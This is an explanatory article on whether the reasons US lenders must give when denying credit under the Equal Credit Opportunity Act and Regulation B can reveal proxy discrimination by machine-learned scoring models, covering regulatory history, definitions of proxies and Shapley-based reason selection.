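# Do the reasons lenders must give for denying credit expose proxy discrimination by learned models?

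## What lenders must tell the people they turn down

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give that person the specific reasons. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 federal law against discrimination in lending. Lenders usually meet it by sending a short letter, called an adverse action notice, that lists a few reasons, such as length of employment or too many existing debts. Congress wanted the notices partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to base them on an applicant's race or sex.

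Some lenders now use statistical models that have learned from past loans which applicants tend to default. Such a model can disadvantage people of one race or sex without receiving data on either. It may use a proxy, which is a seemingly neutral input, or a combination of inputs, that predicts default by standing in for the protected characteristic. An adverse action notice may not reveal a proxy, since the applicant sees only the few inputs that the lender lists.

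The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who live on public assistance or who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, so long as it never counts old age against an applicant. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as lowering applicants' scores because they are women. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, which some statutes make unlawful unless the lender can justify the rule. For example, a minimum loan size could have a disparate impact if one protected group mostly asks for small loans, whatever the lender intended.

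### How a lender scores an applicant

A lender collects figures from the application form and the credit report, and sometimes from other sources, such as the cash flows in a bank account. A formula turns these inputs into a score that represents the applicant's estimated chance of default, and the lender sets a cutoff. If the cutoff is a 10 per cent chance of default, an applicant with an estimated chance of 9 per cent gets the loan, and one with 11 per cent gets an adverse action notice.

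The older kind of formula is a points scorecard. The Senate banking committee considered scorecards before the 1976 amendments, and its report is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). A typical scorecard of the time used eight to twelve characteristics, and lenders told the committee that age was one of the best predictors. According to the report, in spring 1974 one large retailer was writing off 6.85 per cent of balances a year among customers who had scored 180 to 189 points, and 0.91 per cent among those who had scored 330 or more. Some senators worried that scoring judged each applicant by the statistics of other people, but most of the committee thought a carefully built scorecard was fairer than a loan officer's impressions.

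A scorecard assigns points to each answer on a credit application and adds them up. Ten years at one address might earn 40 points and six months 15, and that 25-point gap is the same whatever the applicant's other answers are. Anyone who has the scorecard can work out how many points an applicant lost for a short residence.

A learned model such as gradient-boosted trees works differently. A decision tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the person has moved in the last year or whether card balances are above half the limit. Each path through the questions ends in a small adjustment to the score. The training software starts with the same estimate for everybody, typically the average default rate. It fits a small tree to the estimate's errors on past loans, adds a fraction of the tree's correction, and repeats this, often hundreds of times. An applicant's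 score is the sum of the adjustments from all the trees, which a standard formula converts into a probability.

Because each tree applies several tests in sequence, the effect of one input can depend on the others. A model might estimate a 4 per cent chance of default for people who have neither moved recently nor opened a new card, 5 per cent for those who have done one of these things, and 14 per cent for those who have done both. With the cutoff at 10 per cent, the lender refuses an applicant who has done both but would have approved them had they done only one. Neither the move nor the card carries a fixed number of points, so the lender can no longer read off a sheet a single figure for how much the move counted against this applicant.

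The software finds these combinations in the data without anyone having to choose them. Several federal agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that automated systems can correlate data with protected classes, and that the systems' inner workings are sometimes unclear even to the developer.

### The duty to give reasons

Before 1976 lenders seldom explained why they turned applicants down. Representative Leonor Sullivan complained that many rejected applicants went to the credit bureau, found nothing adverse in their files and still didn't know why they had been refused. She tried to add a right to reasons to the House bill, but the proposal failed in committee on an 18–18 tie. The Senate committee included such a right in its own version, and the right became law in March 1976 as section 1691(d).

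Under the U.S. Code, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, revokes it or changes the terms of an existing account, it owes the applicant a statement of reasons, unless it is refusing more credit to someone already in default. The lender can either send written reasons every time or send notice of the right to ask for them. An applicant who gets a notice has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

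Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds detail at 12 CFR 1002.9. The statement must be specific and must indicate the principal reasons for the denial. It is not enough for a lender to cite its internal standards or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, publishes more detailed rules in its official comments on that section, *Comment for 1002.9*. Comment 9(b)(2)-2 requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. For scoring systems, comment 9(b)(2)-4 limits the reasons to factors the system actually scored, and the lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant could not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The comment gives "age of automobile" as an example.

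Lenders must disclose a factor that mattered even if it seems odd, which could help expose a proxy, but other comments make the notice less revealing. Under comment 9(b)(2)-3, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence". Comment 9(b)(2)-1 does not fix the number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 lets lenders choose among methods for picking the reasons, and the comments do not directly define "principal".

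Applicants may also receive a second list, which is easy to confuse with the reasons. If a lender used a credit score in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law on credit reports, requires the lender to disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. This law sets a binding limit of four factors, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. Key factors explain the credit score, but the lender may have based its decision on its own model, which uses a bought-in score as one of many inputs. Under the CFPB comments, disclosing the key factors therefore does not count as giving the reasons for the refusal.

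### Learned models and the withdrawn guidance

None of those rules mentions machine learning, but the CFPB applied them to it in two circulars, which are guidance documents for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It said that the law does not permit a lender to use a model if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The usual workaround is to calculate an explanation after the model has produced its score. The CFPB noted in a footnote that such explanations approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may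 not be possible for more opaque models.

A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how lenders word their reasons. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, but the CFPB's position was that a lender can't use the closest match if it is inaccurate or vague. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that profession matters only as a guide to income. If a lender cuts a credit line because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender would likely have to name the type of establishment, the location or the goods.

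That reading matters for proxies because a vague label can hide the detail that would make a reader suspicious. Regulators have not always drawn the same conclusion from the comments. The Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook* observed in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* that the freedom not to explain how or why a factor counted may help lenders whose models rely on factors that consumers would not understand. The CFPB argued in its 2023 circular that, because lenders need not explain the connection, it is even more important that they state the factor precisely.

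The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars with the date 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The agency gave three reasons in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025): it wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies; it was cutting back its own enforcement, so it needed less guidance; and nobody could claim to have relied on documents that were not binding. It also complained that much of the guidance strayed from the statutes, but it did not specifically criticize either credit circular, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

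Section 1691(d), Regulation B and the comments therefore still require accurate and specific reasons. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July 2026, changed the regulation's provisions on disparate impact and two other subjects, but not those on notices. Lenders have, however, lost an official answer to borderline questions like the one about profession, and they have less reason to expect the CFPB to question them. Some states are instead tightening their rules. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

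### What Congress expected the notices to do

The Senate committee's report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file gives two main purposes for the notice. One is to give applicants practical help. Applicants who learn that they were turned down because they recently changed jobs or already had too much debt know what to work on, and those turned down because of wrong information can correct it. A brief answer is enough for this purpose, and the committee wrote that a short checklist would be sufficient.

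The other purpose is to prevent discrimination. The committee called the duty "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation". It reasoned that a lender who knows he may have to explain a decision is much less likely to base it on improper grounds.

This is a theory about a person with something to hide. The committee considered discrimination "almost presumptively intentional", and a loan officer who turns people away for their race does know the real reason and can fear having to state it. Where a model has formed a proxy in training, there may be no such person. The lender may know no more than the applicant until somebody calculates the reasons, and it cannot be deterred from a practice that it has not noticed. For the notice to work against a proxy like this, it has to expose the proxy to someone, and that requires three things to be true:

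1. The reasons in the notice are accurate, in that they match what the model did with this applicant.
2. Accurate reasons name the proxy.
3. Someone who reads the reasons recognises the proxy for what it is.

The committee never set out the argument this way, and it had little need to when a loan officer or a twelve-line scorecard made the decision. With a learned model, each premise can fail separately. The law requires accurate reasons, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such a requirement does not specify how to produce accurate explanations or check them. Accurate reasons might still omit the proxy if it consists of many weak signals, none large enough to count as a principal reason.

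Readers can fail to recognize discrimination even in the simplest notice. One sample letter in the Senate report, dated April 1974, turns an applicant down for "length of residence". That may be a sensible measure of stability, but every recent immigrant falls short on it, and the letter reads the same whether or not the lender is using it to keep immigrants out. Someone other than the applicant could spot the problem, such as a lawyer, a bank examiner, or a member of the lender's own staff who sees the same reason thousands of times. The staff member is probably the most hopeful case for the theory. But the committee did not expect much of paperwork. When it extended the time limit for lawsuits to two years, it explained that discriminatory practices are "not apparent from the face of particular documents or contracts".

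## What proxy discrimination is and how a model comes to practise it

A short time at one address can predict default in more than one way. People who move often may miss more payments, wherever they come from. Or immigrants may default more often in a lender's data for reasons unrelated to moving, such as having less family money to fall back on, and may also be more likely to have a short residence. Length of residence is a proxy for national origin only to the extent that it predicts default by picking out immigrants. A lender that looks only at residence and default will see the same correlation in both cases.

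### Why an input predicts

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) sets two conditions for proxy discrimination. A neutral-looking practice must disproportionately harm members of a protected group, and it must be useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm. Redlining, in which lenders refused to lend in mostly Black districts, meets both conditions, since many lenders drew the lines to keep Black customers out.

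A firm can practise proxy discrimination without intending to. If a protected characteristic predicts something the firm may legitimately want to know, such as who will default, an input that tracks the characteristic can improve the firm's predictions, and the firm may use that input without knowing why it works.

Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a variant in the family, which is presumably why membership predicts insurance claims. The model discriminates by proxy on genetic information, because membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer also knew who carried the variants. It probably does not discriminate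 by proxy on race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because membership would predict claims about as well as before if the insurer knew everyone's race instead.

Many ordinary credit inputs correlate with a protected characteristic without being proxies in this sense. Where women earn less than men, a minimum income requirement for an overdraft will exclude more women. But people with higher incomes find it easier to repay, whatever their sex, so a lender who knew every applicant's sex would still want to know their income.

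### What the model contains

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, instead look for proxies inside the model. They treat the model as a program made up of parts, such as a single question in a decision tree or a sum of several inputs. The model uses a proxy if one of these parts correlates strongly with a protected characteristic and also influences the decision.

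Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that serves four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the white postcodes, its rule sorts people by race and is a proxy. If it lends in one white postcode and one Black postcode, the rule is not a proxy, even though anyone could guess applicants' race from their addresses. A more devious bank also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline, so that its approvals no longer correlate with race. They still count this as proxy use, because the program's decision depends on a step that separates white postcodes from Black ones.

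The correlation has to run in both directions, so that the part predicts the characteristic and the characteristic predicts the part. They measure it as

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

where X is the part's output, Z is the protected characteristic and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once one knows Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the decision would change if one replaced the part's output for one random applicant with its output for another. An auditor picks a minimum for each measure and lists the parts that reach both. A person then has to judge which of those are acceptable, because Datta and colleagues do not regard every use of a proxy as discrimination.

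### Where the definitions disagree

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares these definitions with several others and applies them to difficult cases, such as predicting sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant. The test result correlates with race and the prediction relies on it, so a definition based on correlation and use could count the test as a proxy for race. Tschantz finds that odd, since the test is far more closely related to the disease than race is. Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids the problem, because the test would predict the disease just as well if the model also had each patient's race. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, the human judge would have to decide the case.

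The devious bank uses a proxy under Datta and colleagues' definition but not under Prince and Schwarcz's, which requires disproportionate harm, because the bank has arranged its approvals so that none shows. The definitions also require different evidence. An auditor applying Datta and colleagues' definition needs the model's code and the applicants' protected characteristics, but not repayment data. Prince and Schwarcz's definition does require repayment data, because it depends on why an input predicts repayment.

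Tschantz concludes that no single set of conditions defines proxy discrimination and that it comes in degrees. Even the correlation between an input and a protected characteristic depends on the population measured. His hypothetical input correlates strongly with a protected characteristic in the United States, not at all in Georgia, and strongly again in Atlanta. He also warns that a broad definition would rule out almost all classification. For credit, that is a good reason to prefer Prince and Schwarcz's definition. So many credit inputs correlate with race, sex or age that lenders need a way to distinguish inputs like income from proxies like surname without relying entirely on someone's judgement.

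### Testing an input with and without the characteristic

Suppose a lender predicts default from the number of times an applicant has moved in the last five years, and finds that each move adds 0.50 percentage points to the chance of default. When the lender refits the model with national origin as a second input, each move adds only 0.20 points. The 0.30-point difference is the part of the prediction that came from national origin.

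Economists call this omitted variable bias. In a simple linear model,

coefficient without the characteristic = coefficient with it + (effect of the characteristic × its slope on the input)

Suppose immigrants default 6 percentage points more often than other applicants who have moved equally often, and each extra move raises the probability that an applicant is an immigrant by 5 percentage points. The coefficient on moving without national origin in the model is then 0.20 + (6 × 0.05) = 0.50. So 60 per cent of that coefficient reflects national origin. If the coefficient had stayed at 0.50 when national origin was included, moving would have been an ordinary predictor on which immigrants happen to score badly.

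It can also fall to zero. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that predicts default perfectly from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status, both inputs lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by identifying divorced people.

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose a remedy based on this reasoning. The modeller includes the protected characteristic when fitting the model, so that the other coefficients no longer absorb its effect, and then calculates scores using its average value for everyone. In the example, each move would count for 0.20 points instead of 0.50. Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed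 workers, and report that it can remove proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than a ban on the disputed inputs would.

The comparison has weaknesses as a test. Tschantz points out that some fitting methods share weight among inputs that carry the same information. If an input and a protected characteristic were exact copies of each other, one such method, ridge regression, could give each a coefficient of 0.5, where either one alone would have received 1. An auditor who saw the input's coefficient halve when the characteristic was added might call the input a proxy, but the characteristic's coefficient would also halve if the input were added second. Gradient-boosted trees have no single coefficient per input, so the auditor must compare some other measure of how much the model uses the input.

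A more basic difficulty is that the lender needs to know the characteristic. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex outside mortgage lending. The regulation makes an exception for lenders who want to test their own compliance, but very few use it.

### Four inputs

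A surname is close to a pure proxy. There is no obvious reason for it to predict repayment except through ethnicity or family origin, so its coefficient should drop to about zero once the model includes those. Kumar and colleagues note that surnames are informative enough for the CFPB to have combined them with addresses to estimate borrowers' race in some enforcement actions.

A postcode can reflect local conditions, such as job losses or falling house prices, that make default more likely for everyone in the area, but in a segregated city it also reveals race. Controlling for race should therefore reduce the postcode's coefficient without bringing it to zero, and the reduction should vary between cities.

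A college's default rate, the share of its former students who default on their student loans, is harder to classify. It might reflect what its graduates earn, or mainly who attends. A lender could first add the applicant's own income to the model. If the college's rate still predicted default, but adding race then removed most of its coefficient, the earnings explanation would look weak.

Card utilisation, the share of a credit limit that someone is using, is probably the most defensible of the four. It may well correlate with race, since people with less wealth have less cash to pay down their balances. But it measures fairly directly how stretched a borrower is, so it should keep most of its coefficient. A 2007 Federal Reserve study provides some support for this. The Federal Reserve matched a national sample of credit records with Social Security data on race and concluded that credit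 characteristics do not act as proxies for race. Kumar and colleagues caution that the Federal Reserve used its own definition of a proxy, which they think has limitations.

Datta and colleagues' definition would classify these inputs differently. A raw surname would not count as a proxy, because knowing someone's ethnicity does not tell you which of thousands of surnames they have. The definition would cover a step in the model that divided surnames into Hispanic and other. A cutoff on card utilisation could also be a proxy if it happened to correlate strongly enough with race, however well it predicted default.

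### How a proxy forms from weak signals

A model can also build a proxy out of many inputs that each reveal very little about the protected trait. Nobody chooses such an emergent proxy, and none of the inputs has to look suspicious on its own.

In a simple example, there are two groups of equal size and 11 yes-or-no fields, such as whether someone shops at a certain chain or has a certain kind of phone contract. Each field matches group membership 60 per cent of the time, and the fields are independent within each group. Guessing a person's group by majority vote of the fields gives the right answer if at least 6 of the 11 match. The chance that exactly 6 match is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or 22.1 per cent, where 462 is the number of ways to pick 6 fields out of 11. The chances for 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 are 23.6, 17.7, 8.9, 2.7 and 0.4 per cent. The guess is therefore correct about 75 per cent of the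 time with 11 fields, and the same calculation gives about 98 per cent with 101 fields.

| Fields in the vote | People the vote classifies correctly | Association, by Datta and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.015 |
| 11 | 75% | 0.11 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.75 |

If two groups default at different rates, guessing which group people belong to improves the prediction of default, so training will tend to produce that guess even though no lender asks for it. Suppose 8 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B default, and the fields are connected with repayment only through group membership. Of the people whose first field points to B, 60 per cent belong to B, so their default rate is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4 per cent. For everyone else it is 9.6 per cent. The training software finds that small gap, and a similar one for every other field.

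Each field that points to B multiplies the person's odds of being in B by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each field that points to A divides them by 1.5. If 6 fields point to B and 5 to A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the estimated chance of default is again 10.4 per cent. If only 5 point to B, the estimate is 9.6 per cent. A lender with a cutoff of 10 per cent will therefore refuse everyone for whom most fields point to B. That is about 75 per cent of group B and 25 per cent of group A, although 88 per cent of group B would have repaid.

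Fields in real data overlap, which weakens the effect. For example, people who shop at one chain may also tend to have the same phone contract. If every pair of fields had a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, 101 of them would predict a person's group correctly only about three-quarters of the time, and adding more would hardly help. The danger therefore depends on how much new information each field adds, as well as on the number of fields.

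Emergent proxies are also hard to find by searching a model's code. Datta and colleagues' method can recognise a proxy that is the sum of several inputs, even when those inputs are not next to each other in the program. But they acknowledge that it considers only one expression at a time, and that many expressions with weak influence could together have a strong one. A boosted model could spread the 11 fields across hundreds of trees.

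### Why removing inputs does not solve it

The model in the example never had group membership as an input, so deleting it would change nothing. Deleting suspicious fields helps only a little, since the vote is still right 73 per cent of the time with 9 fields instead of 11. Prince and Schwarcz expect the same of real models: if an insurer may not use genetic test results or family history, its model can use television viewing, spending habits and location instead.

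In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that lending law is wrong to try to prevent algorithmic discrimination by controlling inputs, because excluding protected characteristics is ineffective and can widen the gaps between groups. She trained a hypothetical lender's algorithm on mortgage applications from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston dataset. She simulated default rates by modelling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to match published figures. Because the simulated defaults are based on past rejections, they may reflect lenders' prejudices as well as real risk, so the simulation is better evidence of how exclusion fails than of how large the gaps would be.

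Hiding a characteristic from a model can hurt the people this is meant to protect. Suppose a short credit history is a bad sign for most applicants but means nothing for recent immigrants, whose earlier borrowing was in another country. A model that has national origin as an input can learn this exception. Without that input, the model applies an average penalty to everyone with a short history, including the immigrants who don't warrant one.

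A stricter policy would let algorithms use only a short list of approved inputs. Gillis objects that this makes predictions much less accurate and entrenches disadvantage, because people poorly served by traditional credit data would lose the chance to show in other ways that they are good risks. She would rather have regulators test how the algorithm affects different groups.

Evidence from actual loans is less alarming about how much models gain from reconstructing race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) studied 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013, and counted a borrower as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared older statistical models with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A random forest might treat racial groups differently because its flexibility lets it better capture the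 true relationship between, say, income and default, or because it works out race from the other inputs. Fuster and colleagues call the second mechanism triangulation.

Ordinary mortgage data revealed a fair amount about race. Given a random pair of borrowers, one Black or Hispanic and one not, the random forest identified the Black or Hispanic borrower 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An older model did almost as well. But race added little to the prediction of default. On the same kind of measure, the random forest scored 0.8634 without race and 0.8641 with it. A random forest with race predicted default better than the better of the older models, and race accounted for 6 per cent of that improvement when the researchers added it first and 9 per cent when they added it last. On another measure of accuracy, its share was 8 or 23 per cent.

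Most of the improvement therefore came from flexibility. That doesn't rule out proxies, because the older models could reconstruct race nearly as well and may already have been using it. A small gain in overall accuracy can also hide a larger change for a minority of borrowers. The models also used standard inputs such as income, credit score and loan size, not shopping or browsing records. Still, an emergent proxy requires both that the inputs reveal race and that race helps predict default beyond what the other inputs can predict. In these mortgages, race seems to have helped only slightly.

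The model's flexibility alone was enough to produce unequal results. In Fuster and colleagues' simulation of a competitive mortgage market, the random forest raised the share of Black applicants who got a loan from 77.7 to 79.3 per cent. It also raised the average interest rate for Black borrowers by about 0.04 percentage points, while the average for white non-Hispanic borrowers fell slightly.

### The case for using whatever predicts

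Some people think the search for proxies is misguided and that any input that predicts repayment is fair, whatever else it correlates with. A lender loses the same amount on a bad loan whichever input predicted the default. A lender that has to give up a useful input will lend to some people who can't repay and refuse others who can, including members of the group the restriction is meant to help. Lenders say that credit scoring has expanded lending to minority applicants compared with other methods, and Kumar and colleagues find this credible. As of 2022, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on grounds of disparate impact.

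Lending rules partly support this view. Fagan quotes an official comment on Regulation B that allows lenders to ask for credit-related information even if it indirectly reveals marital status. There is also a moral argument for the view. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose work Tschantz discusses, held that the law bans even statistically accurate discrimination partly because open use of race reinforces hostile attitudes. They hesitated to condemn a proxy that nobody has noticed, since it can't reinforce those attitudes.

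Prince and Schwarcz reply that a law banning the use of a characteristic even where it predicts well already rules out accuracy as an excuse. If race may not lower an applicant's score, a combination of 101 fields that identifies race 98 per cent of the time should not lower it either, because the applicant is no better off when the lender uses race indirectly. This argument does not apply to income or card utilisation, and in the example of the frequent movers it applies to only 0.30 of the 0.50.

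But some of that 0.30 may not reflect national origin itself. Immigrants presumably default for other reasons, perhaps smaller savings or less secure jobs, and national origin could itself be a proxy for those. Prince and Schwarcz accept that proxy discrimination is least likely where a protected characteristic predicts an outcome only through something else that the firm could measure. If a lender collected good data on savings and job security, national origin might no longer help to predict default, and reconstructing it would then not improve the model's predictions.

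The dispute is sharpest when that better data is missing, because removing the proxy then makes the model less accurate. Under Fagan's rule, a lender should drop a proxy whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. When it does, Fagan suggests lawmakers could cap how much a model may rely on proxies, and adjust the cap as courts and developers learn more about particular inputs.

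## How a score is turned into a few stated reasons

A learned model may score an applicant on hundreds of inputs, but the notice usually lists at most four reasons. A proxy can appear among them only if the lender's method for choosing reasons selects it. A common approach is to compare the rejected applicant with a reference applicant, a real or invented person whom the lender would have approved. The lender works out how much of the difference between their scores comes from each input, groups related inputs and ranks the groups. It then prints a standard phrase, or reason code, for each of the top few.

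This procedure covers decisions that rest on the score alone, and the CFPB's comments set separate rules for other cases. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as a reason. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the factors the officer reviewed, even if the model also scored those factors.

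### Points lost on a scorecard

For scoring systems, comment 9(b)(2)-5 describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The average can be that of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or that of all applicants. Suppose the passing score is 200 and an applicant gets 160:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
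|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 15 | 35 | 37 |
| Time in job | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Card balances | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Payment record | 80 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 160 | 203 | 234 |

Compared with people who just passed, this applicant lost the most points on length of residence (20), followed by card balances (15). Compared with all applicants, they lost the most on card balances (30), followed by length of residence (22). A lender that gave only one reason would therefore cite length of residence, the possible proxy for national origin, under the first method but not the second.

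Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official method, but the comment does not define how similar they must be. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that it is also unclear whether firms use the two official methods at all.

### Dividing a score gap

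A learned model has no sheet of points to consult, so some lenders at first built a second, simpler model that imitated it, and explained that model instead. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), people in the field now widely recognise that such imitations cannot accurately measure how much each variable matters in the original model, and lenders should not use them for notices.

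The alternative is a post-hoc attribution, a calculation that divides the original model's score among the inputs after the model has scored someone. Many attributions use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. In credit scoring, the inputs are the players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, proposed baseline Shapley, which divides the difference between an applicant's score and one reference applicant's score among the inputs.

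The calculation starts with the reference applicant's profile and swaps in the rejected applicant's values one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. That movement can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the calculation repeats the swaps in every possible order and averages the results for each input.

Take the earlier example of the recent move and the new card, but suppose that a new card alone now means a 7 per cent chance of default. The other figures stay at 4 per cent for neither, 5 for a move alone and 14 for both. The reference applicant has done neither and the rejected applicant has done both, so there are 10 percentage points to divide:

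| Order of swapping | Added by the move | Added by the new card |
|---|---|---|
| Move first | 1 | 9 |
| Card first | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The new card accounts for 6 points and the move for 4, so the card would come first in the notice. With more inputs, the general formula for input k is

contribution of k = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

Here K is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes k, including the empty set, with |S| the number of inputs in S. The term f(S) is the model's score for a profile that takes the inputs in S from the rejected applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before k does. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has a weight of one half, as in the table.

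The contributions add up to the whole gap. An input with the same value for both applicants contributes zero, however heavily the model relies on it, because swapping it does not change the score.

Baseline Shapley needs only one reference profile, whereas some other versions average over many applicants' values. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the versions give very different results, and that some can attribute part of a score to an input the model does not use. A lender that gave such an input as a reason would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored.

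### The Wells Fargo proposal

The best-documented industry proposal comes from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies baseline Shapley to rejected credit applications. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the gap in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default) because lenders typically fit their models on that scale. In the example of the move and the new card, this would change the shares from 40 and 60 per cent to 37 and 63.

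The demonstration used 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten inputs each. The distribution of each input came from credit bureau data. The model was a neural network that could not lower someone's estimated risk for having more late payments, more credit enquiries or a shorter credit history. It rejected anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 25 per cent. The reference applicant was a composite with the 75th-percentile value of every input, and had an estimated chance of default of 1.6 per cent.

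One rejected applicant had a 29.4 per cent chance of default. Length of credit history accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap in log-odds, credit enquiries in the past year for 31 per cent, and card enquiries in the past two years for 6 per cent. The two enquiry counts were highly correlated, and Nair and colleagues suspected that this had affected how much of the gap the method assigned to each. When they treated the two as one group, enquiries accounted for 36 per cent.

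Grouping made more difference for an applicant with an 85.8 per cent chance of default. Three measures of late payment accounted for 31, 29 and 17 per cent of the gap, and credit history for 26 per cent. A notice that listed the top four inputs would have given late payment as three of its four reasons. When the inputs were grouped, late payments accounted for 76 per cent and credit history for 30 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because low-risk features elsewhere in the record had negative shares.

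Grouping inputs also avoids a technical problem. Balance and credit limit together determine card utilisation, so replacing one of these three figures without the others creates a profile that nobody could have. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, therefore replace all three together. They note that a group's contribution does not generally equal the sum of its inputs' separate contributions. Some lenders still add up the separate contributions. According to *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, published by the online lending company Upstart, the company calculates a Shapley-based value for each input and then combines the values within predefined groups.

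Grouping also keeps the calculation manageable. Baseline Shapley requires a score for every possible mixture of the two applicants' inputs, so ten inputs require 1,024 scores and 20 require about a million. Nair and colleagues consider 20 inputs feasible and recommend combining larger sets into fewer, distinct measures. According to FinRegLab, some lenders' models have thousands of inputs, although banks tend to prefer fewer.

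### Choosing the reference applicant

Baseline Shapley works with any reference applicant, so whoever uses it must choose one. Nair and colleagues say it is common to use a profile with values at or near the maximum for every input, and suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. A lender could also use the approvable profile closest to the applicant's own, which would show the smallest changes needed for approval. That profile would differ between applicants, which might be hard to explain to customers, and uncertainty in the model would make its exact values unreliable.

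Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants who want to improve need to know where they fell short of qualifying, not how they differ from an ideal customer. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 supports the same choice, since it describes a comparison with people who just passed. By this standard, the reference with a 1.6 per cent chance of default was much too favourable for a lender that approved people with up to a 25 per cent chance.

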